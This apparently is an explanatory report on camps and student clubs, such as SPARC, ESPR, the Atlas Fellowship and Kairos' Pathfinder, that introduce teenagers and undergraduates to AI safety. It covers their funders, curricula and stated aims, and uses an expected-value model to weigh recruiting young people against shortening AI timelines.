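# Recruiting high school and undergraduate students into AI safety

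## What is being recruited for, and through which programmes?

Since 2012, a handful of free summer programmes, and more recently a network of student clubs, have introduced teenagers and early undergraduates to the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, partly in the hope that some will go on to work on those risks. The summer programmes are small, with about 30 students at a typical camp, and look for students with unusual ability, most often in mathematics. The clubs are based at universities and recruit more widely.

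AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control over it. Technical researchers study problems such as alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intended) and interpretability (working out what goes on inside a trained model). Policy staff draft and argue for rules that governments and companies might adopt. Others, known in the field as generalists, organise events, make grants, hire, and start new organisations. Kairos (2026), a nonprofit that supports student clubs and research training, argued that generalists had become scarcer than researchers. It was then hiring generalists itself, at base salaries of $105,000 to $145,000, rising to $200,000 in the San Francisco Bay Area. The field therefore recruits for a wider range of skills than the mathematical talent the first programmes sought.

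### The circles behind the first programmes

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and act on the most effective ways of doing good. Its members compare cause areas, which are broad problems that someone might devote a career or donations to, such as AI risk, global poverty or animal welfare. Coefficient Giving (2025) sets out the usual criteria: how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, how little philanthropic money it already attracts, and how much additional funding could achieve. The foundation considers AI safety a classic case for philanthropy because frontier AI companies benefit immediately from new capabilities, while the risks are uncertain, distant and mostly fall on others.

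Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of the programmes described here. It was called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz (GiveWell, 2017). It started funding AI safety in 2015. Some of that money pays for research and some for field-building, which means bringing people, including students, as well as money and institutions into a field.

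Rationality training teaches people to reason and decide better with tools from probability, decision theory and psychology. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Californian nonprofit, ran workshops of this kind for adults, and many of the people involved were also worried about AI. Open Philanthropy gave CFAR just over $1 million in 2016. According to Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality — General Support*, the foundation was mainly interested in the workshops because they drew people into effective altruism, and CFAR wanted more people to work on AI risk. A CFAR summer programme in 2015 had already found researchers for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early AI safety organisation. Open Philanthropy also thought that CFAR's workshops had played a significant part in the founding of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale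 risks from technology.

The first programme for teenagers, the Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC), came out of this small community. Davey (2018), in *Teaching Today's AI Students To Be Tomorrow's Ethical Leaders*, names five founders: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Andrew Critch, Anna Salamon and Yan Zhang. By 2016, according to Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality — SPARC*, Salamon was running CFAR, Critch worked at both CFAR and MIRI, and Christiano and Steinhardt were graduate students in computer science and AI. The Future of Life Institute, which may exist partly because of CFAR, gave SPARC a three-year grant in 2015.

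Davey reports that the founders, who worry about AI, teach general reasoning to schoolchildren because they expect some of today's best mathematics students to become AI researchers. They argue that the more thoughtful and broad-minded those researchers are, the more likely they are to build AI safely. On this argument, a camp can do good even if none of its students takes a job in AI safety, as long as some of them end up in or near AI development with better judgement than they would otherwise have had.

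### Three audiences

The summer programmes take school pupils aged about 13 to 19, who include nearly all the minors recruited. The European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR) accepts those aged 16 to 19, and its *FAQ* attributes the lower limit to venue restrictions. For the Atlas Fellowship, which ran in 2022 and 2023, Atlas Fellowship (2023) gives a range of 13 to 19, although the launch announcement, Atlas Fellowship (2022), gave 14 to 19. A British school's news item, *Perse students chosen for groundbreaking US education project*, independently confirms that Atlas chose minors. Three of the school's four successful pupils in 2022 were in the Lower Sixth, the year in which English pupils turn 17, and the fourth was in Year 11, the year below.

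Early undergraduates usually come in through a university group, a student club that teaches AI safety or AI policy and helps members find work in the field. Many groups have outside funding. Newcomers typically start with an introductory fellowship, an unpaid reading and discussion course lasting several weeks. At Atlas, by contrast, "fellowship" meant a scholarship and a summer programme. Most undergraduates are legal adults, though a few first-year students are 17.

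The students who run these groups are both recruits and recruiters, and nonprofits support them directly. Kairos, for example, runs the semester-long Pathfinder Fellowship, which gives them a mentor and money for their group's expenses. It reserves personal stipends for selected graduate students, so undergraduate organisers are normally unpaid. Organisers, too, are nearly always adults.

Programmes don't always separate school pupils from university students. FABRIC, the Prague nonprofit that runs ESPR, also runs a camp called the Program on AI and Reasoning (PAIR). FABRIC's *Apply to ESPR and PAIR 2026* says PAIR is open to anyone aged 16 to 21, so a school pupil and a third-year undergraduate can be in the same class.

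### The main programmes

SPARC still describes itself as a programme for roughly 30 students. Its appeal for donations, Manifund's *Supplementing Summer Program for Applied Rationality and Cognition 2026 (SPARC)*, gives the camp's length as ten days, whereas the early camps lasted two weeks. Borderless' applicant listing, *SPARC Summer Program*, gives the 2026 location as California State University East Bay.

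| Programme | Began | Ages | Length | What a participant receives | Present status | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPARC (United States) | 2012 | High school students | Ten days; formerly two weeks | Free place | Active; 2026 dates 22 July to 1 August | Manifund; Borderless |
| ESPR (Europe) | 2016, as EuroSPARC | 16–19 | Ten days; eight in 2016 | Free place with meals and lodging; travel scholarships | Active; 2026 dates 26 July to 5 August | ESPR; FABRIC |
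| Atlas Fellowship (mostly California) | 2022 | 13–19 | About 11 days | Free place and a scholarship: $50,000 on offer in 2022, $10,000 in 2023 | Closed in November 2023 | Atlas Fellowship |
| University groups (worldwide) | No single date | Mostly 18 and over | Introductory course: several weeks. Pathfinder: one semester | Members: a free course. Organisers: a mentor, $500 to start a group, then a budget | Growing; over 100 organisers a semester in Pathfinder | Kairos |

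The main events fall in this order:

- **2012.** SPARC holds its first camp. Open Philanthropy's 2016 grant page gives the programme's age as three years, which is too low: Critch, in *SPARC 2013 curriculum development workshop*, refers to the 2012 camp as the first.
- **2016.** Open Philanthropy makes its first grant to SPARC and pays for EuroSPARC, a European pilot for about 20 students. The pilot becomes ESPR the following year.
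- **2022.** Large sums arrive. Atlas launches in April, and by July it has $5 million from Open Philanthropy and another $5 million from the Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, according to EA Forum's *Atlas Fellowship*.
- **November 2022.** FTX collapses into bankruptcy and the Future Fund goes with it. Atlas runs for one more summer and announces its closure a year later.
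- **2024.** Open Philanthropy makes an "exit grant", a last payment before it withdraws, to SPARC and another to FABRIC.
- **July 2025.** Open Philanthropy closes its funding programme for university groups and passes most AI safety groups to Kairos. Covarrubias and Topaz (2025), in *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*, announce the replacement.
- **2026.** Kairos raises $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years of work.

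The last three entries show opposite trends for the two age groups. *SPARC — General Support* and *FABRIC — General Support (2024)* show Open Philanthropy winding down its funding of camps for teenagers. When it handed the university groups over to Kairos, Open Philanthropy stressed that it still thought highly of student organisers and expected Kairos to support them more actively than a foundation could. Kairos counted 65 Pathfinder fellows at 51 universities in 11 countries in autumn 2025, and the programme had more than 100 organisers a semester in 2026.

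SPARC costs between $100,000 and $150,000 a year and has $120,000 from quantitative trading firms, though its staff would rather not have those firms as their only sponsors. ESPR relies on a grant from another donor, Carina Initiatives. These sums are hard to compare directly with the $50 million, which also covers a research mentoring scheme, workshops and an incubator for new organisations. Even so, the main focus has clearly moved from school to university.

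### How openly the programmes aim at AI safety

Students who join a Pathfinder group know what it is for. Kairos funds only groups that focus on AI safety or AI policy, and refers effective altruism groups to the Centre for Effective Altruism. PAIR is nearly as clear about its purpose. It has AI in its name, but its advertised subject is how current AI systems work and how they relate to theories of the human mind, with no mention of safety.

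ESPR and SPARC are harder to classify because they teach AI safety alongside many other subjects. ESPR's list of sessions puts information theory, cryptography, communication skills, game theory and judgement under uncertainty before AI. SPARC's 2026 description lists "AI literacy (more safety oriented)" with estimation, causal inference and agency, by which the staff mean a student's sense of being able to start things unprompted. There are classes on AI safety, topology and markets. Davey reports that SPARC held more than ten classes on machine learning, AI safety and existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) across 2016 and 2017 combined. Zhang, the director, told Davey that the staff talk about effective altruism a great deal but do not push students to join it.

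The organisers and funders were more direct when writing to one another. The summary of SPARC's 2015 project for the Future of Life Institute, which Open Philanthropy reproduces, proposed a camp for "extraordinarily gifted high school students" that would cover career choice, with AI safety research "as a primary consideration". The camp would include many classes on AI and related technical subjects, but only two specifically on AI's effects on society. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2016 that it was especially interested in SPARC's potential to make students more aware of effective altruism and of risks from advanced AI. A former participant also wrote, in *SPARC applications are now live*, that people around CFAR started the camp to interest mathematics students in AI alignment and effective altruism, and that its aim has since widened.

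Getting students interested in AI safety was probably one of SPARC's purposes by 2015 at the latest, and probably took up a modest part of the timetable. The accounts agree, and two of them date from the programme's early years, though none is conclusive by itself. Applicants for an AI safety grant have good reason to emphasise AI safety, and a camp that advertises to families has reason to emphasise general education. The former participant attended years after the founding and was presumably repeating what others had said.

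Descriptions of ESPR also conflict. Davey called it "explicitly focused on AI risk" in 2018, which fits poorly with both the programme's present description of itself and Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant page, *Center for Applied Rationality — European Summer Program on Rationality*. That page describes a varied curriculum connected mostly to science and mathematics, but it also says the foundation expected ESPR to orient participants towards problems the foundation considered high-impact. Davey may have been thinking more of that aim than of the classes.

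The Atlas Fellowship's own publicity was ambiguous about how much the programme focused on AI. For its second summer, Atlas listed the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking) as an elective, alongside climate change and ending poverty, and said the programme was not designed to change anyone's career plans. But on its official site, Atlas promised that the programme that year would have a special focus on AI.

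## Why look for people so young?

A camp for 16-year-olds is a slow way to staff a research field. Its students must finish school, and usually a degree, before they can do much of the work, while some adults with the right training could start within months. The founders and funders recruited teenagers anyway. Their reasons are scattered over grant pages and announcements, but together they amount to an argument with five premises:

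1. A few people produce much of a field's progress.
2. Selectors can pick out some of those people while they are still at school.
3. Teenagers have not yet chosen a degree or a career.
4. A brief exposure to a problem, such as a ten-day camp, can change what they choose.
5. A change made that early lasts for decades.

If all this is right, money spent on a well-chosen teenager should buy more useful work than the same money spent on someone older.

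All five premises are empirical, but some are easier to check than others. Few people would dispute that most 16-year-olds have yet to choose a career, though the same is true of many 20-year-olds. Studies, mostly of mathematical talent, have examined whether selectors can spot future researchers at school. The claim about decades is partly a forecast, because a career in AI safety can last only as long as there is AI safety work to do. The argument also depends on the value judgement that AI safety is a better use of these students' abilities than whatever they would have done instead. Outcome data can't settle the moral question of whether, and how openly, recruiters may act on that judgement with minors.

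### What the founders and funders wrote

In the 2015 project summary for the Future of Life Institute (reproduced by Open Philanthropy), SPARC's organisers made AI safety research "a primary consideration" in career choice. They wanted the next generation of AI researchers to care about safety, and proposed looking for them among pupils such as those who compete in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the best-known school mathematics contest.

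In 2016, Open Philanthropy argued for giving SPARC $304,000 over two years, when the camp's whole budget had been about $90,000 the year before. The foundation reasoned that if SPARC grew stronger, more of the country's best young mathematicians would take up effective altruism, and through it the causes that the foundation tended to fund. It admitted that it could not easily assess the camp's impact, since SPARC was only a few years old and its students were still at school. It relied instead on its good opinion of the instructors and on conversations with people who knew the camp. The students' backgrounds gave it firmer evidence that they were unusually able.

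Part of the 2016 case for funding SPARC was about its instructors rather than its students. SPARC had no full-time staff, and nearly all its instructors were volunteers who also handled the logistics. Open Philanthropy thought several of them did important work elsewhere. The first goal it listed for the grant was to save their time by helping to pay for a logistics manager, a benefit that would be immediate and wouldn't depend on any student changing course.

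Open Philanthropy gave similar reasons, in less detail, for its later grants. For a renewal of $560,000 over two years, it again cited students of "extremely high potential" and the possibility of greater awareness of effective altruism. ESPR received $340,000 over two years for a workshop of about 40 students. When Open Philanthropy gave the Atlas Fellowship $5 million in 2022, it described the aim as helping talented high school students into "highly impactful careers", and counted the grant as part of its work to enlarge the community trying to reduce global catastrophic risks. It gave Atlas a further $1.8 million, describing the program as doing applied research on large-scale talent search, which means finding unusually able young people through tests, contests or open applications.

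Open Philanthropy looked for a broader range of aptitudes in young people than the olympiads might suggest. In a call for proposals, it listed aptitudes for research, rising in important institutions, founding organisations, communicating ideas and building communities.

In its first announcement, in April 2022, the Atlas Fellowship gave a different reason for choosing high school students. It argued that many of the world's problems are short of talent, and that much of that talent is "stuck in high school", rowing to get into Harvard or proving academic ability in other time-consuming ways. On this view, little is lost by redirecting teenagers' time, because so much of it now goes to impressing admissions officers. Money and a serious intellectual community might free that time immediately, years before the student has a career to change.

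### Can ten days change a career?

SPARC's director, Yan Zhang, gave Davey a reason to think that a short camp could matter. Most of the students had already won mathematics or computing olympiads, so a little more mathematics would do little for them. They had learned much less about other things, such as how to argue productively or how to think about where their work might do good, so an hour spent on those could help them more. This is a plausible reason why a camp might have a large effect, but it doesn't show that one does.

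*Open Philanthropy is seeking proposals for outreach projects* (2021) describes some survey evidence for reaching people early. Respondents often said it would have helped to hear about effective altruism before university, because they could have planned their studies better, including what to major in. When they were asked how to interest people like themselves, 10% of responses suggested starting younger, particularly in high school. Several respondents said SPARC and ESPR had helped them. But the respondents had already become interested in the ideas, so the survey leaves out students who heard the same ideas at 16 and went on to do what they would have done anyway.

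Attempts to reach school pupils more widely had gone badly. *High school EA outreach*, a review on the EA Forum, pooled the results of several projects that used different methods and took more than five years of full-time work in total. Only three students had become involved enough to join a university group or change career because of the projects, which comes to at least 20 months of work for each student. The reviewer was surprised, and guessed that one organiser's work accounted for more than three-quarters of this success.

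Open Philanthropy replied in the 2021 call that these less targeted projects were poor evidence about programmes for carefully selected students. That's a reasonable objection, because a talk to a whole year group has little in common with ten days with 30 olympiad medallists. It also means the case for the camps depends heavily on selection. If brief exposure rarely influences ordinary pupils, the camps are justified only if it influences very able ones much more often, or if influencing even a few of them is very valuable.

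The Atlas Fellowship's organisers had a more encouraging impression of their programme. After the first summer, they judged that it had been "fairly transformative" for roughly 30% of fellows. This subjective estimate covered new friendships and greater self-confidence as well as faster learning in mathematics or AI safety, so the share whose careers changed could be much lower.

### Counting the useful years

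The value of reaching one person can be broken into four parts:

**Expected value = (chance of changing their path) × (chance they become productive) × (productive years before the work stops mattering) × (value of a year's work)**

The number of productive years depends on how soon the person can start and how long human work on the problem remains useful. Suppose everyone retires at 65. If *H* is the number of years from now until the work stops mattering, *a* the person's age and *d* the delay before they become productive, then

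**Productive years = min(*H*, 65 − *a*) − *d***

or zero if the result is negative. The work might stop mattering because AI does the research better than people can, because someone solves the problem, or because a catastrophe comes first.

When funders began backing the camps, they could reasonably think of *H* in decades. Even in *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, the programme that replaced the 2021 call, Open Philanthropy considered it possible that AI would transform civilisation in "the coming decades". Current forecasts are much shorter. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately and substantially slows development. By this they mean, roughly, AI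 so good that a company would rather keep it and dismiss all its human researchers than employ the world's best researchers without it. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

AI already does some of the research that the camps hoped to find people for. In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, published its own figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from 1% in March, according to a Reuters report on the figures, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Soni, 2026). It collaborated with people on more than 90% of the research but did none of it fully autonomously. In a sample week in July, safety accounted for about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic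 used for AI research, and 12% of the computing power used for research that AI carried out.

The table compares a 16-year-old, a 20-year-old student and a 30-year-old professional with relevant skills. In the short timeline, human work matters for three more years, until the end of 2029, which is longer than the AI Futures Project's forecast suggests. In the long timeline, it matters for 30 years. A year's work is worth one unit whoever does it. The probabilities and delays are illustrative guesses, based on the assumption that younger people are easier to redirect but less likely to become productive, partly because a teenager has several years in which to lose interest.

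| | 16-year-old | 20-year-old | 30-year-old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of changing their path | 10% | 8% | 3% |
| Chance they become productive | 20% | 30% | 60% |
| Years before they are productive | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Productive years, short timeline | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Productive years, long timeline | 23 | 27 | 29 |
| **Expected value, short timeline** | **0** | **0** | **0.036** |
| **Expected value, long timeline** | **0.46** | **0.65** | **0.52** |

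Under the long timeline, the three have similar values, and small changes reorder them. For instance, raising the 16-year-old's chance of changing path from 10% to 12% puts them ahead of the professional. Under the short timeline of three years, a 16-year-old who needs seven years to become useful contributes nothing, however talented or easily persuaded they are, because every other factor is multiplied by zero. Under an intermediate timeline of ten years, the values are 0.06 for the 16-year-old, 0.17 for the 20-year-old and 0.16 for the professional.

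The formula also weakens the premise that an early change lasts for decades. On these assumptions, a 16-year-old gains more productive years than a 30-year-old only if human work stays useful for more than 41 years. The 16-year-old never gains more than the 20-year-old, because both start useful work at 23 and retire at 65. The advantage of reaching someone at 16 must therefore come from something other than extra years of work. The student may be easier to influence or may choose a better degree, or the camp may find someone whose yearly work is worth far more than other people's. This last possibility makes the claim that a few people produce much of the progress especially important. If the 16-year-old's yearly work were worth five times the average, their expected value under the long timeline would be 2.3, well above that of the 20-year-old or the 30-year-old.

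Cost can matter more than any of this. SPARC's current budget is $100,000 to $150,000 for about 30 students, or roughly $3,300 to $5,000 each. A former SPARC student whom Atlas had turned down estimated on the EA Forum that Atlas, which gave $50,000 scholarships, spent $80,000 to $90,000 per fellow. That is at least 16 times as much. If 2% of SPARC's students became productive AI safety workers, the rate assumed in the table for a 16-year-old, about a third of Atlas's fellows would have had to do the same for Atlas to produce as many per dollar. This doesn't count any good the scholarships did in themselves.

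### Replies to the short timeline

One reply is that nobody knows the timeline, and the AI Futures Project's changing estimates support this. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo judged in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. By April, Kokotajlo had moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In November, the group estimated that the speed-up of AI research by AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by then had been less than 4% under even the group's most aggressive model.

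The biggest reason for the November change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and was 1.4 times when METR included models from other companies. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier research.

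This uncertainty helps the young more than one might expect, because the long timeline contains so many more years. Suppose the short timeline has an 80% chance and the long one 20%. The 16-year-old's expected value is then 0.09, which is lower than the 0.13 for both the 20-year-old and the professional, but not negligible. A deliberate slowdown would also help. Lifland and colleagues call for one, ideally an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If governments and companies managed it, today's pupils might have time to finish their training.

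But the result depends on assuming that a year's work is equally valuable under both timelines. If AI is about to take over its own development, a competent person's work in the next two years might be worth far more than an ordinary year of research in the 2040s. If it is ten times as valuable, the professional's figure rises to 0.39, about four times the 16-year-old's. Anyone who thinks timelines are probably short and the remaining years are unusually important should therefore spend the next dollar on adults. Some of Atlas's staff eventually left to work on AI safety themselves.

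Another reply is that able students don't need seven years of training, or even three. If the 20-year-old in the table could be productive after one year, their expected value under the short timeline would be 0.048, higher than the professional's. But a student with one year of training is presumably less likely to be productive than one with three. If that halves the chance, the expected value drops to 0.024. Either way, the undergraduate is roughly level with the professional. A 16-year-old who took two years would have an expected value of only 0.02, or 0.01 with the same halving, and would be trying to do research while finishing school.

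Some undergraduates already contribute by running AI safety groups while studying for their degrees. But much of this work consists of recruiting other students, who then need training themselves, so, like the camps, it is less valuable the shorter the timeline. Research could suit a very able beginner better, although AI may take over beginners' tasks first, because METR had the clearest evidence of AI progress on the kind of well-defined problems that supervisors can safely give a novice.

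SPARC's founders would probably have been less troubled by this, because they also hoped to produce people who reason well in any field. Davey quotes Zhang as saying that SPARC wanted its students to become leaders "whether it's AI, academia, medicine, or law". If that works, some of the effort will still have been useful even if the forecast is wrong. Even under a short timeline, people will have to decide whether to slow AI development and whom to trust with it, and better judgement among voters, officials and company staff would help.

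There is a little evidence for the first step. In the Atlas Fellowship's anonymous surveys, which had response rates above 80%, the median fellow reported using everyday reasoning techniques about weekly several months after the programme, up from about monthly before it. These are self-reports with no comparison group, and using a technique more often is very different from making better decisions about AI. The reply is also not enough to support the founders' case, because someone who leads a hospital or a law firm in 2050 does little for AI safety if the important decisions come in 2028. If the aim is to improve judgement in those decisions, the obvious people to train are the adults who will be making them.

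## What happens at the summer programmes for teenagers?

SPARC and ESPR work in much the same way because ESPR's founders modelled it on SPARC. Students live together, take small classes on reasoning for part of each day and fill the rest with talks, games and projects, many of which they organise themselves. Only a few classes are about AI, although some of the instructors have worked in AI safety.

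### Getting in

Many applicants probably hear of the camps through circles close to the organisers. In its 2026 notice on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, FABRIC invited every reader of the right age to apply and asked others to share the link. The blog Astral Codex Ten, which has many of the same readers, has also advertised the camps. One of its notices, preserved in *European Summer Program on Rationality*, jokingly called the organisers "the European branch of the conspiracy". News of the camps also spreads by word of mouth. Homerton College, part of the University of Cambridge, lists the camp in *European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR)* because current students who had attended recommended it.

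SPARC doesn't ask for grades, test scores or references. Applicants write about achievements or projects they are proud of, and staff briefly interview some applicants. According to Borderless, students from any country can apply until the end of their first year at university, but SPARC generally doesn't accept students below 11th grade (age 16 or 17).

ESPR and PAIR share a longer application, described in FABRIC's *Application process 2026*. The form contains a task and some open questions, and FABRIC suggests spending no more than two hours on the questions. Applicants who pass do about two more hours of tasks, and the best of them have an online interview. Applicants may use a language model if they name it and explain how they used it, though FABRIC warns that it doesn't expect the model's answers to be interesting.

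Owen Shen, who attended EuroSPARC in 2016 and interviewed applicants for ESPR the next year, doubted in *Unofficial ESPR Post-mortem* that admissions staff could predict much about how applicants would do. Some of the students the staff took a chance on did well and others did not, and he thought the 50th best candidate might have done about as well as the 20th. In his view, much of the selection had already happened through the advertising, which reached mostly able students. He still believed the interviews had kept out some poor choices, though this is hard to check because nobody sees how rejected applicants would have done.

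### A day at camp

At SPARC, students have three seminars between nine and noon, then electives, activities and free time, with a speaker after dinner. Classes have six to eight students and are mostly discussions, according to SPARC's *Student life*. Staff and students have two rest days for outings and whatever else they want to run. In 2017, SPARC made half its classes optional at a former student's suggestion, and Davey reports that the rooms were still full.

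ESPR's published example day begins with a class on Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief given new evidence. The class applies the theorem to medical tests. Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a test detects 90% of cases but also gives a positive result for 9% of healthy people. Of 1,000 people, 10 have the disease, and 9 of those 10 test positive. About 89 of the 990 healthy people also test positive. Someone with a positive result therefore has about a 9% chance of being ill, far less than most people would guess.

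The next class is about why talented people so rarely set themselves ambitious goals and carry them out. Another covers manipulative rhetoric, such as a car salesman's claim that an offer ends today. After lunch, students go for a walk and look for things they have never wondered about, such as what discoloured a patch of wall. They then take a class called "statistical street fighting", about how people mislead others with true statistics. In the late afternoon, students run their own sessions on anything from swing dancing to Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. The day ends with short talks, stargazing and, at midnight, more mathematics.

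SPARC also holds a "Fermithon", a contest in rough estimation named after the physicist Enrico Fermi. A typical question is how many piano tuners work in Chicago. Students can get close without knowing the answer by combining guesses about the population, the share of households with a piano and the number of pianos one tuner can service. According to Manifund, the contest is meant to improve students' calibration, which is the match between how sure people are and how often they are right. If a well-calibrated student is 90% sure of each of 100 answers, about 90 of them will be correct.

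Other SPARC classes are closer to university courses. One covers causal inference, which means working out from data whether one thing causes another or merely accompanies it. For example, students could use it to ask whether the camp contributed to its alumni's success or simply picked people who would have succeeded anyway. A former Jane Street trader teaches the class on markets. The AI safety teachers have worked at MATS, a research mentoring programme, and BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses. Guest speakers come from companies such as Anthropic, Stripe and the investment firm Citadel.

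The earlier camps spent more time on everyday habits, judging by *Things SPARC*, a 2016 account by Evan Chen, who was a student at SPARC in 2013 and 2014 and a counsellor in 2015. He remembered a class on posture and another on "aversion factoring", finding out why you avoid something, such as exercise, and fixing the cause. He learned to climb trees to get used to discomfort. He credited SPARC with perhaps a quarter of the life skills he regularly used, including telling 70% confidence from 90% and dropping activities that weren't worth the time. He wrote that the camp had also made him more willing to take unusual paths, such as more or less leaving high school to train for the IMO, but that the social skills classes had little lasting effect on him.

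Chen's list doesn't mention AI or effective altruism. He was recalling what had stayed with him, so the omission is weak evidence about what SPARC taught, but it suggests that a keen student could attend twice and come away with other things. In 2018 he added that the description had become less accurate, partly because his views had changed and partly because SPARC had "changed direction substantially" since 2015. He didn't say what the new direction was.

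Both camps leave much of the programme to students. SPARC students have built a zip line to carry food between buildings and written software for a real-life version of a Minecraft chase game. ESPR lets students set the agenda on the final day, and one group persuaded the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram to give an online talk. In 2017, ESPR staff sent students into London to persuade companies to do them favours. Shen thought this was among the camp's most successful activities and that the camp should have run more like it.

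Many alumni value the people they meet more than the teaching. ESPR's former students consistently tell the organisers that the classes "aren't the point". According to Davey, SPARC's founders reached a similar view and scheduled one-to-one conversations because they thought these often did more than the classes.

### After the camp

Through the ten-day camp, students can also join a group that stays in touch. In its appeal on Manifund, SPARC describes supporting alumni who want to run mathematics contests at their colleges or organise retreats for programmers and writers. SPARC has also helped international and lower-income alumni apply to American universities. Open Philanthropy made alumni events one of the goals of its 2016 grant because it thought the events could increase the camp's effect.

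Some students come back as staff, as Chen and Shen both did. ESPR counts almost 400 alumni, most of them still at university or younger. Chen considered the peer group a bigger benefit than people realise, because it is hard to keep examining your own thinking when nobody around you does the same. If he is right, the camp's influence can continue after the ten days end, because some students then have several years of friends who talk about the same things. These friendships make a lasting effect on careers more plausible, but they also make it harder to tell what the camp itself contributed.

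### How much of the timetable concerns AI

SPARC's 2016 and 2017 camps together held more than ten classes on AI and existential risk, an average of a little over five per camp. If each two-week camp had about ten teaching days with three seminars a day, as the current timetable suggests, these classes filled roughly a sixth of the seminar slots.

Much of that was ordinary computer science. Davey names six of the classes. Jacob Steinhardt taught "Machine Learning" and "Tensorflow" (a programming library), and John Schulman taught "Optimization". Paul Christiano's "Effective Do-Gooding" was presumably about altruism in general. Only Christiano's "Irresponsible Futurism" and Michael Webb's "Long-Term Thinking on AI and Automization" sound as if they were mainly about the future AI might bring. AI safety in the narrow sense may therefore have taken up only two or three seminars in a fortnight,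 though students and instructors could also have discussed it a lot over dinner, since Christiano and Steinhardt were there.

Less information is available for 2026. None of SPARC's four sample classes is about AI, and neither is any session in ESPR's example day. Organisers choose such samples to attract applicants, so the samples may not be typical. SPARC does have AI safety classes, but its staff have not said how many.

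### How the stated purpose changed

Before the second SPARC, in 2013, Critch listed three teaching objectives. Students would learn mathematical tools for "world-scale decisions", including basic machine learning and ways to compare charities or public policies. They would learn to notice biases in their own decisions, including career choices. They would also practise working with people, so that they could join teams tackling important problems. This was close to a training course in effective altruism, although Critch did not call it that. Two years later, the application to the Future of Life Institute focused on AI. By 2018, Zhang was describing SPARC as a camp for future leaders in any field.

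SPARC's 2026 funding appeal uses the phrase "AI literacy (more safety oriented)", which brings safety back as one part of a broader course. The appeal also describes students who arrive already interested in mechanistic interpretability, consciousness and policy. The organisers can no longer assume, as the founders could in 2012, that a gifted 16-year-old has heard little about the risks of AI, and a camp has less effect when it tells students what they already know.

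SPARC describes itself differently to families. On its front page, it promises "quantitative rigor" and "personal growth" and mentions alumni who became researchers or lead valuable companies, but does not mention AI.

ESPR's description of itself has moved the other way. ESPR (2021) listed AI safety among its subjects and Shahar Avin, an existential-risk researcher, among its past speakers. ESPR's 2026 description lists "AI evaluation" instead of AI safety. The change may be smaller than it looks, since testing what AI systems can do is a large part of safety work. ESPR has also had less need to cover AI in depth since FABRIC started PAIR, a separate camp for it. In 2025, FABRIC described PAIR as covering AI and reasoning, and ESPR as covering "Everything, including AI and Reasoning".

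Open Philanthropy's reasons for funding SPARC also changed. It mentioned both effective altruism and AI risk in 2016, but only effective altruism when it renewed the grant in 2018. Good Ventures' *Center for Applied Rationality — SPARC (2022)* (2022) adds longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a leading moral priority.

### The 2017 dispute at ESPR

In 2017, the first year under the name ESPR, the camp's staff had not agreed beforehand on what it was for, and they argued about it while running the camp. Shen, who worked on communications and logistics as well as admissions, blamed a mission statement so broad that everyone could support it. The organisers had kept it vague because they wanted people from many backgrounds. Shen wanted students to become more involved in effective altruism and the rationality community. Others wanted a more playful camp, where students could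 explore many ideas without anyone pressing particular ones on them.

The staff who objected to promoting a cause largely got their way. Students had classes on machine learning, cognitive psychology, effective altruism, cryptocurrencies and salsa dancing, and heard two visiting speakers on effective altruism and existential risk. Shen came to agree with much of the objection, but he thought the variety had a drawback. Students kept saying they had no idea how to explain the camp to their families, and he suspected they had trouble organising what they had learned. He guessed that about six of them got a lot out of it as an introduction to effective altruism or rationality. A reader of his account objected on moral grounds to recruiting students under the name of rationality training, and Shen mostly agreed.

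The staff had been just as vague about who did what. Shortly before the camp, Shen used some spare time to put the students' travel details into a spreadsheet. This made him the person who knew about transport, so later transport jobs came to him too, and each one made the work harder to explain to anyone else. He concluded that a camp should define each role in advance, and that staff with different aims should state them openly and negotiate an agreement before the students arrive.

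This is only Shen's account, and he warned that colleagues who had contributed as much saw things differently. It still shows how much a camp can differ from what its funder intended. Three months earlier, Open Philanthropy had funded ESPR hoping to steer participants towards its own priorities. Shen had wanted something similar, but his colleagues talked him out of it. Funders' hopes are therefore poor evidence of what instructors told students.

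### The camps that grew out of ESPR

ESPR began as an offshoot of SPARC and later produced offshoots of its own. Jan Kulveit, who now leads an AI alignment research group in Prague, became its director in 2019, and a new Czech organisation took over running the camp. From 2022 the team received more money and began to hold several camps a year. In 2023 it grouped them under the name FABRIC.

| Camp | Ages | Format | Status in 2026 |
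|---|---|---|---|
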